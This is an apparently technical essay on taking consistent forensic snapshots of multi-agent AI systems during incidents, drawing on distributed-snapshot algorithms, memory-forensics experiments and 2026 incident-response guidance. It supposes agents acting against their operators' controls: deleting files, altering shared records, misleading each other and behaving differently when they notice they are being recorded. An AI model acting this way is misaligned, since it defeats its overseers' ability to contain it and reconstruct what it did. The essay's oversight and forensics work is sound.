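A property that is false in the snapshot may still have become true while the snapshot was running. For example, "B has paid C" is false in the snapshot, so B had not paid C when A started recording. But B could have paid C immediately after recording its own state, and the snapshot would not include that payment. In contrast, "B has received m1" is true in the snapshot, so it was true when the snapshot ended.

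Chandy and Lamport cited a finding by Gligor and Shattuck that many of the existing methods for detecting deadlocks were incorrect or impractical, and suspected that the designers had not properly understood how the states of single processes relate to the state of the whole system. A monitor that uses consistent snapshots can't report a ghost deadlock like the one among the three servers, because any deadlock in *S*\* still exists when the snapshot ends.

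A snapshot can show a temporary condition that never occurred, or miss one that did. Here it shows A and B holding 70 credits each, which was never true in the system. B held 40 credits for a while after the snapshot started, but the snapshot records B's balance as 70. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2020) list "Was this file opened at some time?" among the questions for which snapshots are not useful, because the system's state may have changed since.

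Investigators can sometimes replace a passing condition with a stable one. For example, instead of checking whether an agent has a file open, they can check whether its log contains an entry for opening the file, which remains true as long as nobody deletes or overwrites the entry. They can then use a snapshot that includes the log to find out whether the agent had opened the file before the snapshot. This works only if the agent's software was already keeping the log when the agent opened the file.

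Intervention can also end a condition that would otherwise have lasted. Chandy and Lamport note that deadlock is not strictly stable if somebody can break it and restart the work. People limiting the damage after an incident deliberately end such conditions, so a snapshot started afterwards may not include the one the investigator is looking for.

### Cost in markers and time

The algorithm sends one marker on each channel. If *n* agents can all send messages directly to each other, there are *n*(*n* − 1) channels, which means 90 markers for ten agents and 9,900 for a hundred. If one of the hundred agents is a coordinator and the other 99 are workers that communicate only with it, 198 markers are enough.

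The time a snapshot takes depends on how many channels a marker has to cross to reach the most distant agent. Kshemkalyani and Singhal express this as O(*d*), where *d* is the network's diameter, the largest number of channels on the shortest path between any two processes. When all agents can reach each other directly, the snapshot takes at most two message delays, one for the first agent's markers to reach the others and one for the others' markers to arrive. In a system with one coordinator, a snapshot that a worker starts takes three. These figures are in message delays rather than seconds because the algorithm sets no limit on how long a message may take, so one slow channel can delay the whole snapshot.

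Markers are small, so most of the overhead usually comes from saving the states. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) points out that each process has to record its local state atomically, with no other event in the middle. A process with a large state may have to stop working while it does so. The snapshot also has to store the messages in transit, and there may be many if a receiver has fallen behind.

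### Apache Flink's checkpoints

Flink, the stream-processing software on which Flink Agents runs, takes its checkpoints with an algorithm derived from Chandy–Lamport. A Flink job consists of operators. Sources read data in, other operators transform it, and sinks write out the results. At any moment, the operators are at different points in the data. *From Aligned to Unaligned Checkpoints* (Heise and Ewen, 2020) gives the example of a sink writing data from 11:04 while the source is already reading data from 11:06.

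Carbone, Fóra and colleagues (*Lightweight Asynchronous Snapshots for Distributed Dataflows*, 2015) designed Flink's checkpointing method to avoid saving all the records in transit, which made earlier kinds of snapshot larger than necessary. A coordinator inserts a marker, called a barrier, at every source. Each source records its state and sends the barrier on with the data. When an operator with several inputs receives a barrier on one of them, it stops reading that input until a barrier has arrived on all the others. Then it records its state, sends the barrier on and resumes reading.

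This waiting is called alignment. When the operator records its state, it has processed every message ahead of the barriers and none behind them, so there are no messages in transit to save. The main difference from Chandy and Lamport's algorithm is that an operator waits for its last barrier before recording its state, whereas a process in the original algorithm records its state no later than its first marker and then logs the messages that arrive on the other channels.

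Alignment alone fails if data can flow in a loop, because an operator in the loop would wait for a barrier that cannot arrive until the operator itself has sent one. In Carbone and colleagues' algorithm, the operator copies its state and sends the barrier on as soon as barriers have arrived on all its inputs except the channel that closes the loop. It then logs everything that arrives on that channel until the barrier comes back, which is Chandy and Lamport's receiving rule. Agents that answer each other's messages, as A and B do, form such loops, so their snapshots would have to include messages in transit.

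According to Heise and Ewen, barriers align within milliseconds when data flows freely. But if one operator falls behind, the barriers queue with the data, and the Apache Flink documentation page *Stateful Stream Processing* says alignment can then take hours. Flink has therefore offered unaligned checkpoints since version 1.11. In these, an operator forwards the first barrier immediately, ahead of the waiting data, and the checkpoint includes the data that the barrier has overtaken. The documentation describes this as closer to the Chandy–Lamport algorithm.

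Unaligned checkpoints write more data to storage. Apache Flink's *Checkpointing under backpressure* explains that an operator also can't handle a barrier while it is still processing a record, so one slow record can delay the checkpoint. Users can start with an aligned checkpoint and switch to an unaligned one if it takes longer than a set time, such as 30 seconds. Until version 2.3.0, a restarted job with a lot of saved in-transit data could go for hours without completing a new checkpoint because it had to process that data first. Apache Flink (2026) added an option in June that removes this restriction, but it is off by default.

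Flink can also skip alignment without saving the data in transit. An operator then keeps processing all its inputs until the last barrier arrives, so its saved state may include the effects of records that followed the earlier barriers. Those records are orphans because the operators that sent them had already saved their own states. After a restart, Flink processes them a second time. Some engineers accept these duplicates for speed, but an investigator examining such a checkpoint would find the effects of records with no trace of their being sent.

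Flink's savepoints are more suitable as evidence than its ordinary checkpoints. A savepoint is a checkpoint that a user triggers by hand, and it does not expire when newer checkpoints complete. But savepoints are always aligned, so they may take longest when the system is overloaded, as it may well be during an incident.

### The argument for AI agents

An agent's scaffold sends and receives everything on the model's behalf, so the scaffold could do what the algorithm requires of a process. It would record the agent's state, send markers to the other agents' scaffolds and log the messages that arrive in the meantime. It would not have to include the markers in the model's input. If the algorithm worked on agents as it does on ordinary processes, investigators would obtain a consistent snapshot without stopping the agents, and they could use it to detect any stable condition that was true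 when recording started. This argument has five premises:

1. **Each participant can record its own state.** The recorded state must contain everything the participant would need to carry on from that moment, and the participant must be able to record it as a single step.
2. **The channels are known, reliable and ordered.** A marker has to travel along every channel by which one participant can influence another. If a channel is missing from the list, its messages may be absent from the snapshot or become orphans. If a marker is lost, the algorithm never ends, and if a later message overtakes a marker, the consistency proof fails.
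3. **Every participant follows the protocol.** Each one must send its markers before any further messages, log what arrives and hand over an accurate record. Blanton also lists the assumptions that no process fails during the snapshot and that every process takes part within a finite time.
4. **Recording does not change behaviour.** Chandy and Lamport require the algorithm to run alongside the system's ordinary work without altering it. Otherwise the snapshot describes what the participants did under observation, which may differ from what they would have done without it.
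5. **What the investigator is looking for is still present when recording starts.** The guarantee of detection covers only conditions that are true at the start of the snapshot and remain true. If the evidence was in a passing state, the snapshot has to start before that state has gone.

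## Copying a running system or stopping it first

A marker-based snapshot works only if every program it covers already has support for it built in. Investigators of ordinary computers can seldom count on such support. They copy a machine's main memory either while the machine is running or after freezing it. Forensic researchers have measured how much this choice affects the copy. People responding to an incident with AI agents have to make the same choice, possibly while the agents are still doing harm.

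### How a live copy becomes inconsistent

Main memory is divided into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes each. A typical copying tool reads from one end of memory to the other, which takes a minute or more. Meanwhile, programs keep changing both the pages it has already copied and those it hasn't reached.

Suppose the operating system keeps a list of running programs, and page 10 holds one entry. The entry includes a pointer, which is the address of the next entry, on page 900.

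1. The tool copies page 10.
2. The program listed on page 900 ends, and the operating system changes the pointer on page 10 to lead to the following entry, on page 950.
3. The operating system reuses page 900 for part of a photograph.
4. The tool copies page 900.

In the copy, the pointer on page 10 still leads to page 900, which now contains part of a photograph. Analysis software that follows the list reads nonsense there and may miss every program further down the list, even though the tool copied each page exactly. The copy includes the reuse of page 900 but not the earlier change to the pointer. The records of the planner and the buyer also included an effect without its cause.

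A common form of this fault, page smearing, affects the page tables, which record where in physical memory each program's data are. As a result, an analyst may attribute a page to the wrong program. Ottmann and colleagues cite Case and Richard's finding that smearing is common on machines under heavy load or with more than 8 GB of memory.

The consequences can be serious in a criminal case. Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling (2023), in *An Experimental Assessment of Inconsistencies in Memory Forensics*, describe a machine that keeps user programs at low addresses and the operating system's own records at high ones. If malware infects the machine after the tool has copied the low addresses but before it copies the high ones, the copy lists the malware's threads but lacks its code. An investigator who searches for the code may wrongly conclude there was no malware.

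### Correctness, atomicity and integrity

Vömel and Freiling's three criteria from 2012 separate the ways in which a copy can fail:

- **Correctness:** The copy contains every region of memory, each with exactly the value it had when the tool copied it.
- **Atomicity:** The copy respects cause and effect, which means that the events behind it form a consistent cut.
- **Integrity:** No region changed between a chosen starting moment, written τ, and the moment when the tool copied that region.

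The copy with the broken list is correct but not atomic. It also lacks integrity with respect to the start of copying, because page 900 changed before the tool reached it. A copy can be atomic without having integrity. If the change to page 900 had been unrelated to any page already copied, the copy would still have differed from the memory at τ, but it would have respected cause and effect.

Integrity also covers changes made by the copying software, which needs memory to run. An investigator can set τ just before loading this software to ask how much copying altered the evidence.

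Pagani, Fedorov and Balzarotti objected in 2019 that atomicity is "extremely difficult to measure in practice". A tester would have to track every program's use of memory and work out which changes could have influenced which others. Ottmann and colleagues recount that Vömel and Stüttgen judged this nearly infeasible when they tested three tools in 2013, so they counted possible violations instead. These affected up to 75% of pages. Gruhn and Freiling (2016) compared 12 tools by the time between copying the first memory region and the last. A longer time makes violations more likely, but it does not show whether a particular copy contains any.

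Pagani and colleagues proposed a different criterion, time consistency. A copy meets it if someone could have obtained the same contents by copying all of memory in a single instant. Analysts can look for violations in the copy itself, without a history of every access:

- An object may extend over several pages, some with old contents and some with new.
- A pointer may lead to the wrong contents, as in the list of programs.
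- A stored value may not match what it describes. For example, Linux stores the number of memory areas that each program uses and also lists the areas themselves, so an analyst can compare the number with the list.

They found mismatches of the last kind in more than 80% of the copies they analysed. They also tried ten times to reconstruct a program's stack, the part of memory that records which functions the program is in the middle of running, but only one attempt gave an uncorrupted result. After they changed the tool to copy the most important pages first, the repeated tests gave correct results. They recommended that tools also record when each page was copied, so that analysts can judge which pages are consistent with each other.

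### Three kinds of consistency

Pagani and colleagues did not define time consistency formally. Ottmann and colleagues did so in 2022, and distinguished three kinds of consistency:

- **Instantaneous consistency:** The tool copied all regions at the same moment.
- **Quasi-instantaneous consistency:** The copy has the same contents as some instantaneous copy would have had. All the copied values were therefore in memory together at some moment, even if the tool copied them at different times.
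- **Causal consistency:** The copy is atomic in the sense of 2012.

Causal consistency is weaker than quasi-instantaneous consistency, as the credits example shows. The cut in which A and B each hold 70 credits contains no orphan, so it is causally consistent. But A and B never held 70 credits at the same time, so the cut is not quasi-instantaneous. Chandy and Lamport's algorithm guarantees only causal consistency. An expert with a quasi-instantaneous copy can truthfully testify that the values in it existed at the same time.

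A quasi-instantaneous copy can still break causal order when a value changes and then changes back. If a page goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, its contents are the same whether or not the copy includes those changes. Ottmann and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every event leaves a memory region with a value it has never held before. A transcript meets this condition as long as the scaffold only adds entries to it, but a status field that switches between "idle" and "busy" does not, because its values repeat.

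### Copy-on-write

Freezing a machine gives an instantaneous copy, but operators can't always freeze a production server. Ottmann and colleagues show that copy-on-write produces a quasi-instantaneous copy without freezing the server. When copying starts, the system blocks writes to every memory page. If a program tries to write to a page not yet copied, the processor interrupts the attempt, the system copies the old contents, and the program continues. The copy contains the memory as it was when copying started, however long the copying takes.

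With copy-on-write, the operating system could not have put the photograph on page 900 until the tool had saved the old entry, so the pointer in the copy would lead to the right place.

Ottmann and colleagues suggest using a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and sits beneath their operating systems, to block the pages, because doing so from inside the suspect operating system would alter it more than an investigator should. If the machine is not already virtual, other researchers have developed ways to insert a hypervisor beneath its operating system while it runs.

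Ottmann and colleagues also relaxed the definition of integrity. The 2012 definition counts any change to a region between τ and the time the tool copies it as a violation, even if a program restores the original value first. The 2022 definition only requires the copied value to equal the value at τ. It also permits tools that overwrite parts of memory, as long as the copy contains the original data.

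Copy-on-write covers only one machine, and agents on several machines have no shared moment at which to start copying. Markers could coordinate them. When the first marker arrived, each scaffold would start a copy-on-write copy of its agent, then send markers on and log incoming messages as usual. The agent would pause only briefly, even if saving its state took minutes. This would help meet the algorithm's first premise, that each participant can record its state in a single step.

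### How often live copies are inconsistent

In the 2023 experiment, Ottmann and colleagues made 360 memory copies of a Linux virtual machine with 4 GB of memory. They used LiME, an open-source tool that copies memory from within the operating system. A test program on the machine kept a linked list of 100 elements. Its threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, removed elements at random positions and reinserted them near the front. Each element carried a vector clock, so the researchers could test whether the copied elements formed a consistent cut. They ran the program with one, two or four threads and with no, medium or high load from other programs, making 40 copies for each of the nine combinations.

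In 102 of the 360 copies (28%), the list of running programs was empty or contained a single entry. From the rest, the researchers chose 20 at random for each combination, 180 in all. Of these, 80 contained mismatches in the operating system's records of memory areas, and 73 contained causal inconsistencies in the test program's list.

Mismatches in the system's records depended on load, appearing in none of the 60 copies made without extra load and in 54 of the 60 made under high load. Inconsistencies in the test program depended more on how many threads it ran than on load, appearing in 8 of 60 copies with one thread, 35 with two and 30 with four.

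The 102 failed copies are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem. If changes during copying had caused the failures, one would expect more of them under high load, but they were most common without extra load (42 of 120) and least common under high load (25 of 120). For one of the failed copies, a different analysis program recovered a longer list that included the test program. Ottmann and colleagues therefore consider errors in the analysis software a possible cause. The other figures probably understate the problem on ordinary computers, because the test machine was small, ran few programs and had no graphical interface.

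The researchers found another problem before the main experiment. By default, LiME skips part of a memory range if reading a page there takes more than a second. With that setting on, analysis software could not load 28 of 40 trial copies. Turning it off removed the error. An investigator who discovers such a problem after an incident may no longer have access to the machine, so the researchers emphasize the need to test tools on the target systems in advance.

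### A test for the stricter criterion

Vector clocks can reveal causal inconsistencies but can't show whether the copied values all existed at the same moment. *As if Time Had Stopped* (Ottmann, Cengiz and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for that. A test program numbers all its changes to memory in a single sequence. It stores in each memory region the number of the latest change to that region, and keeps a separate record of which region each change affected.

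Suppose the program changes regions 1, 2, 3 and 2 again, in that order. After the fourth change, the regions hold the numbers 1, 4 and 3. A copy with the numbers 1, 4 and 0 includes the fourth change but not the third, so its contents never existed together. A copy with 1, 2 and 0 matches the memory just after the second change and passes the test.

Researchers made 30 copies and checked them for inconsistencies. For ten of them, they froze the machine from outside while it was playing a video and searching its files, and all ten copies passed. Of the ten copies made during the same activity without freezing, seven failed, with up to 37 inconsistencies each. Of the ten made with little activity, five failed.

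The three busy live copies that passed did so partly by luck. The test program's data lay closer together in physical memory, so the tool copied it within a shorter time. In one of these copies, the largest gap between parts of the data was 2,665 pages, while the worst copy had a gap of 103,122 pages.

### The Windows experiment

*Causal Inconsistencies are Normal in Windows Memory Dumps (too)* (Rzepka, Ottmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to a virtual machine running Windows 10 with 8 GB of memory. The researchers made 180 copies at three levels of activity with one, two or four threads in the test program, and 60 more with eight threads. Windows keeps a tree of the memory areas each program uses and stores the number of entries in the tree. The researchers compared this stored number with the number of entries they found in each copy.

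The researchers excluded one corrupted copy from this comparison. The other 179 copies from the main experiment all contained mismatches. The average number of mismatches per copy rose from 122 at the lowest activity to 963 at the highest. Copies that took longer to make also tended to contain more mismatches. In the test program, 129 of 178 usable copies contained causal inconsistencies, as did all 59 usable copies with eight threads. For comparison, the researchers made five copies while the machine was paused and found no mismatches.

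| Experiment | Machine during copying | Copies with mismatched system records | Copies with inconsistent test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottmann and colleagues, 360 copies | running, no extra load | 0 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| | running, high load | 54 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| Ottmann and colleagues, 30 copies | frozen, high activity | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | running, high activity | 9 of 9 | 7 of 10 |
| Rzepka and colleagues | paused | 0 of 5 | not tested |
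| | running, lowest activity | 59 of 59 | 53 of 59 |
| | running, highest activity | 60 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

A copy with an inconsistency may still be usable. Rzepka and colleagues note that one cannot tell from a mismatch in the number of entries how it would affect an analysis. A copy can also pass the tests with numbered changes and vector clocks and still be unsound, because those tests cover only one program's data.

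The percentages do not apply to AI agents, because the test programs changed linked data constantly, while an agent may spend much of its time waiting for a model's reply. But faults were more common when copying took longer, when the system was more active and when related data lay far apart. All three conditions are likely when an investigator copies several agents' machines one after another.

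### Container snapshots as evidence

Companies often run programs, including agents, in containers. A container is a group of processes with its own files. Management software such as Kubernetes can start, restart and delete containers automatically. Kubernetes has a feature, which is still being tested, for saving a running container. It freezes the container's processes, then saves their memory, open files, network connections and any changes to the container's own files. Within one container, the freeze avoids the faults of a live copy.

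*Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction* (Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues, DFRWS USA 2026) gives two reasons why a single container snapshot has limited forensic value. The snapshot records only one moment, so an investigator can't see how the container's state developed. The container may also overwrite or lose important evidence between the incident and the snapshot.

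They propose taking a series of snapshots instead. Each snapshot after the first saves only the memory pages that changed since the previous one. It also includes the previous snapshot's hash, so later tampering with a snapshot breaks the chain of hashes. An investigator compares neighbouring snapshots. If a process appears in one snapshot but not the one before, it started between the two.

In one test, an attacker tricked a web application into running commands. Three snapshots taken two seconds apart contained, in order, the application's manipulated command, the attacker's remote shell and a command the attacker ran through that shell. In another test, malicious code decoded itself in memory, read a web server's data, sent it out and ended without writing a file. The researchers took 19 snapshots in 43 seconds and recovered the decoded code and the outgoing connection. Neither appeared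 in the container's logs or files.

Each snapshot paused a small web application for 0.24 seconds and the larger web server NGINX for 1.19 seconds. A snapshot every three seconds would therefore leave NGINX paused for about 40% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the overhead as minimal. The snapshots took up 663 MB an hour for the small application and 18 GB an hour for NGINX. Starting frequent snapshots only when an alarm goes off reduces both the pauses and the storage, but the chain then lacks everything that happened before the alarm.

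An attacker can also act entirely between two snapshots, although taking snapshots at random intervals makes this harder to plan. If the attacker controls the host machine, the snapshots cannot be trusted. Snapshots may also contain passwords and session keys, so investigators have to keep them from leaking.

A separate chain of snapshots for each container still does not give a consistent cut across a group of agents. The planner's container may be saved and resumed a second before the buyer's, and the planner can send an instruction within that second. The buyer's snapshot would then include an instruction missing from the planner's. The planner's next snapshot may contain it, but the investigator has to match snapshots by the messages in them, not by their position in the chains.

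### Four courses for a group of agents

When an alarm goes off, responders can pause all the agents, cut off their outside access while they keep running, copy their state and then stop them, or let them run and record what they do.

| Course | Harm | Volatile data | Connections | Consistency between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause everything | stops, except for actions already sent | remain in memory | may time out | consistent if all agents stay paused until the last copy |
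| Cut off outside access | may continue inside the system | keep changing | outside connections fail | depends on how the state is copied |
| Copy, then stop | continues during copying | saved in part, then lost | work until the stop | unlikely without coordination |
| Record while running | continues | saved repeatedly, with gaps | work, with short pauses | consistent if the recording uses markers |

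**Pausing everything** gives a consistent snapshot even if the agents pause at different times, as long as they all stay paused until the investigator has copied every one. Suppose the planner pauses at 14:02 and the buyer at 14:05. The planner can't send its 14:03 instruction, so the buyer can't receive it. The copies include every event that happened in either agent before it paused, so no cause can be missing. Pausing, copying and resuming the agents one by one can produce an inconsistent cut, even though each agent is frozen during its own copy. If the planner resumes at 14:02:30, it sends the instruction at 14:03, the buyer pays at 14:04, and the buyer's copy at 14:05 contains an orphan.

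Staggered pauses can also change events even when the cut is consistent. If the buyer pauses first, the planner may take its silence for a failure and assign the payment to another agent. The records would then accurately describe a payment that the pause itself had caused. Operators should therefore pause the agents as close together as they can. In Stoyanov and colleagues' tests, freezing took less than 9 milliseconds, and most of the pause was spent saving the state.

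Pausing the agents does not stop the external systems they use. A payment already sent may still go through, a hosted model may finish a reply that nobody collects, and a website may close an idle connection. If the agents later resume, they will encounter errors caused by the pause. These errors matter less to an investigator who already has the copies than to an operator who hopes to continue the work. The investigator also has to copy any messages between agents that are waiting in a queue or in a connection's buffers.

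**Cutting off outside access** limits harm to other organisations and leaves memory in place, but the agents can still delete files, alter shared records or mislead each other. An agent whose web requests fail may also retry them, change its plan or delete its temporary files, and each reaction adds to or overwrites the evidence. If the model runs on another company's servers, the operator has to choose between leaving that connection open and cutting the agent off from its model. Cutting access is most useful as a second measure, for agents or processes that the operator can't pause.

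**Copying before stopping** preserves live connections and whatever the agents hold only in memory. It follows the Coalition for Secure AI's advice to make forensic copies before containment. But copying takes time. LiME took about a minute to copy 4 GB, and copying 8 GB from Windows took two to three minutes. In that time, the buyer could make several more payments, and the copy would probably be inconsistent. With copy-on-write, each machine's copy would be consistent, but the payments would continue. Copying first makes sense if the harm is slow or reversible and if pausing would be dangerous, for example because an agent controls equipment that needs constant attention.

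Most volatile data are lost when the agents' processes end, because ending a process releases its memory. Pausing a process does not release its memory. An operator who ends the agents before copying them can recover only what they had already written to disk or sent elsewhere.

**Recording while running** is the only one of the four options that can preserve states the agents left before the alarm, if it started early enough. It does not limit harm, it needs storage, and it may slow the agents. An operator who records continuously will also collect sensitive data during ordinary work. Marker-based snapshots or complete message logs can make the different agents' records consistent with each other. Ottmann and colleagues' advice against complex snapshot algorithms in forensics applies less here, because the operator can build and test the recording before there is any evidence to disturb.

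For most deployments, the best plan is therefore to record a modest amount of data at all times, pause every agent when an alarm goes off, keep them paused until the last copy is complete, and then shut them down. The recording covers the time before the alarm, and the pause limits the harm and makes the final copies consistent. Operators should decide in advance which agents they can't safely pause.

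### The October 2026 guidance

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers both evidence and shutdown. Its ten voluntary practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents, but may also apply to organisations that deploy them. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) describes the guidance as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models.

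The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an attacker hijacks an agent with a hidden instruction, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, so those actions would not make the event a control incident.

The "Respond" stage consists of practice 5, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", and practice 6, "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity". *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises them with the word "then" between evidence and shutdown. But the agencies want organisations to apply all ten practices throughout an incident, and practice 1 includes building mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" once an incident or near-miss is detected. The numbering alone therefore does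 not establish that operators should finish collecting evidence before they stop the agents.

Unlike termination, blocking or containing an agent can leave its memory in place as evidence. The agencies also recommend a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with the means to enforce them automatically. An operator could write the policy so that the automatic response is to pause the agent, and termination requires a completed copy.

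Another recommendation in practice 1 is to use single-use infrastructure where possible and to limit communication between agents to intended channels. A complete record is easier to obtain with fewer channels. Single-use infrastructure makes it harder for an agent to leave something behind for later, but deleting a container after its task also deletes its memory and any files not stored elsewhere. Operators who use single-use infrastructure therefore have to suspend automatic deletion as soon as an alarm goes off.

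## Message order and shared storage between agents

Chandy and Lamport's proof assumes that a marker travels along every path of influence, in order and without loss (premise 2), and that recording doesn't change how the agents behave (premise 4). Groups of AI agents can break both conditions. Some of these failures have had easy fixes since the 1980s, but there is no way to send a marker along an unknown channel.

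### Keeping markers out of the model's input

In Chandy and Lamport's algorithm, an ordinary program can discard the marker once it has recorded its state. A language model can't discard part of its input, and any text there can change its output. If the scaffold passed the model a marker such as "record your state now", it might mention the recording to another agent, drop a plan or act more cautiously. The marker would also stay in the transcript and could influence every later step.

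The scaffold should therefore handle the marker itself and build the model's next input as if no marker had arrived. It should also log the markers where the agent's tools can't read them, or the model may come across them in a file.

Recording can still affect timing. If saving the state delays one message by a second, two messages may reach the model in the opposite order, and it may answer differently. Chandy and Lamport's model allows any finite delay, so the altered run could also have happened without a snapshot. Time limits are a bigger problem, because if the delay makes a tool call time out, the agent receives an error that only the recording caused. Operators can check for this in advance by running the same tasks with and without recording and comparing the number of timeouts.

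### When a message overtakes the marker

Suppose A holds 100 credits, B holds 50 and no messages are in transit.

1. A records 100 credits and sends B a marker.
2. A sends B 30 credits and now holds 70.
3. The credits arrive before the marker. B has not yet recorded its state and now holds 80.
4. The marker arrives. B records 80 credits and records the channel as empty.

The payment is an orphan, so the snapshot contains 180 credits, 30 too many.

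A single network connection normally keeps data in order, but messages can get out of order if a scaffold opens a new connection for each request, retries a failed message after sending the next one, or lets several workers read from the same queue. Messages can also be lost. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a client can reconnect when its stream of updates breaks off, but whether the server resends the missed updates depends on the implementation, according to Google's *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A*. If a marker was among them and wasn't resent, the snapshot would never finish.

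Babaoğlu and Marzullo describe a simple way to restore order. The sender numbers the messages on each channel, and the receiver holds back any message that arrives before its predecessors. In the example, the marker would be number 1 and the payment number 2, so B's scaffold would hold the payment until the marker arrived. But one slow message delays all later messages on its channel, even when no snapshot is running.

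Other algorithms let messages arrive in any order. Mattern's *Efficient Algorithms for Distributed Snapshots and Global Virtual Time Approximation* cites a proof by Taylor that such an algorithm must either delay the participants' work or attach information to their messages. An algorithm by Hélary delays the work. After recording its state, a process sends nothing to a neighbour until it knows that the neighbour has recorded too. With agents, those delays could cause the timeouts that premise 4 is meant to exclude, so attaching information to messages is the better choice.

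### Lai and Yang's colour bit

Lai and Yang (1987), in *On Distributed Snapshots*, replaced the marker with one bit on every message. The bit shows whether the sender had already recorded its state, so it corresponds to Dijkstra's colours, white before recording and red afterwards. Each process follows two rules:

1. A white process may record its state at any time, but if a red message arrives, it must do so before receiving that message.
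2. Along with its state, the process records every message it has sent and received on each channel.

In the example, A's payment is red. B's scaffold reads the bit, records 50 credits and only then accepts the payment, so the snapshot contains the correct total of 150 credits.

The investigator then compares the lists of sent and received messages to find those in transit. If A and B record at the same points as in the earlier run with credits, A has sent m1 and received nothing, while B has sent m2 and received m1. Since m1 was received, nothing is in transit from A to B, but m2 is still in transit from B to A. The snapshot is the same as the one made with markers.

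The colour belongs in the message's header, where the scaffold can read it before the model sees the text. Mattern adds that a process that cannot inspect a message before receiving it can record its state immediately afterwards, as long as that state has not yet changed. For a scaffold, this means recording the state before adding the message to the transcript.

C took no part in these exchanges, so no red message would have prompted it to record. Lai and Yang's algorithm relies on every process eventually recording on its own. If only one process can start the snapshot, it can send a signal that reaches each of the others once. For a hundred agents that can all contact each other, this takes 99 signals instead of 9,900 markers.

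The main drawback is storage, because every process has to keep its whole message history and send it to the investigator. Lai and Yang suggest clearing the histories after each snapshot, provided that the previous snapshot is still available where the new one is assembled. A scaffold that keeps a full transcript already stores most of the history. It only has to add an identifier that lets an investigator match each message's sending to its receipt.

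Lai and Yang prove that an investigator can detect a deadlock without coordinating the recordings. Each process reports, whenever convenient, whether it is idle, which processes it is waiting for, and how many messages it has sent and received on each channel. A group is deadlocked if all its members are idle and waiting only for each other, and the numbers of messages sent and received match on every channel between them. The proof assumes that only a message can wake an idle process, so it does not cover agents that also wake at set times.

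### Mattern's counters

Mattern removed the need for complete histories. A message in transit is always a white message that arrives at a red process, so the red process can send a copy to the process that initiated the snapshot. The initiator also needs the number of copies it will receive, so each process keeps a counter of messages sent minus messages received and includes it in its record. The sum of the counters is the number of messages in transit.

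In the run with credits, A's counter is 1 because it has sent m1 and received nothing. B's counter is 0 because it has sent one message and received one, and C's counter is also 0. The initiator waits for one copy, and the snapshot is complete when A forwards m2.

Mattern also describes a version for cases where forwarding every message is impractical. Each process counts its white messages separately for each recipient. A control message travels round all the processes, collecting their states and counts. If any white messages are still in transit, it goes round again and waits at each process until the messages due there have arrived. The first version takes repeated snapshots by rotating three colours, which requires two bits per message.

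| Method | Needs ordered channels | Added to each message | Extra messages for 100 agents | Messages each agent stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandy and Lamport | yes | nothing | 9,900 markers | those arriving during the snapshot |
| Lai and Yang | no | 1 bit | 99 signals | all sent and received |
| Mattern, with copies | no | 1 bit | 99 signals and one copy per message in transit | none, only a counter |

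The table applies when one agent starts the snapshot and all agents can contact each other directly. It leaves out the messages needed to collect the recorded states.

None of the three methods tolerates lost messages. With Mattern's counters, a lost message leaves the initiator waiting for a copy that never comes, so a recording tool should set a time limit and report how many copies are missing. Lai and Yang's method suits agents with full transcripts, because an investigator can see which messages are missing as well as how many.

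### Model calls that last minutes

The algorithms treat each event as a single step, but a call to a model can take minutes. OpenAI offers a background mode for such calls, in which the scaffold submits a request and checks later for the result. Google's *Background execution* describes a similar service for long reasoning, research tasks and work that involves sub-agents.

Suppose the buyer's scaffold sends a request to its model at 14:00 and receives the reply at 14:10. Between those times, the request is either in transit or already part of the provider's state, along with any partial reply. The scaffold can't detect which, but it can record a pending call with the full request, the time it was sent and the identifier needed to collect the reply. Microsoft (2026) recommends storing such an identifier, called a continuation token, so that a new process can pick up the call after a restart.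 An investigator could also use the token to pick up the call.

Messages from other agents may arrive during a model call. Babaoğlu and Marzullo distinguish receiving a message from delivering it to the program. Suppose the buyer's model is called at 14:00 and the planner cancels the payment at 14:05. The buyer's scaffold receives the cancellation, but the model is still working from the 14:00 input, and at 14:10 it replies with an order to pay. A record that lists only arrivals would make it look as if the model ignored the cancellation, so the snapshot has to show which messages were still waiting in the scaffold's queue.

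If the marker arrives at 14:02, the scaffold can record immediately, with the call pending, or wait until 14:10 and record at the boundary between two calls. Software for resuming work usually records at boundaries. *Safe to Resume?* reports that LangGraph resumes from the boundary between two rounds of steps, and that CrewAI by default saves its state when a task completes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that the Crab system raised the share of correct recoveries from 8% to 100% by aligning checkpoints with the ends of turns.

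If the scaffold waits until 14:10 to record, the queue and the agent's files may have changed, and the transcript may not show how they looked at 14:02. The scaffold would also have to hold back the planner's messages for those eight minutes, because under the marker rules it can't receive anything more from the marker's channel until it records. Recording immediately misses only the unfinished reply, which the scaffold can add later with its arrival time, separate from the recorded state.

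The investigator may have to collect the reply quickly, because OpenAI stores response data for only about ten minutes for projects that have opted for zero data retention. A call's reported status can also change. Jha (2025), in *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, describes cancelling a call, seeing its status as "cancelled" and a few minutes later finding it "completed", with the full response. An operator who cancels calls to contain an incident should therefore check them again later. A copy started from a checkpoint can also lack pending work. *Agent libOS* deliberately leaves the model's pending actions out of any such copy, so an investigator should read the checkpoint itself.

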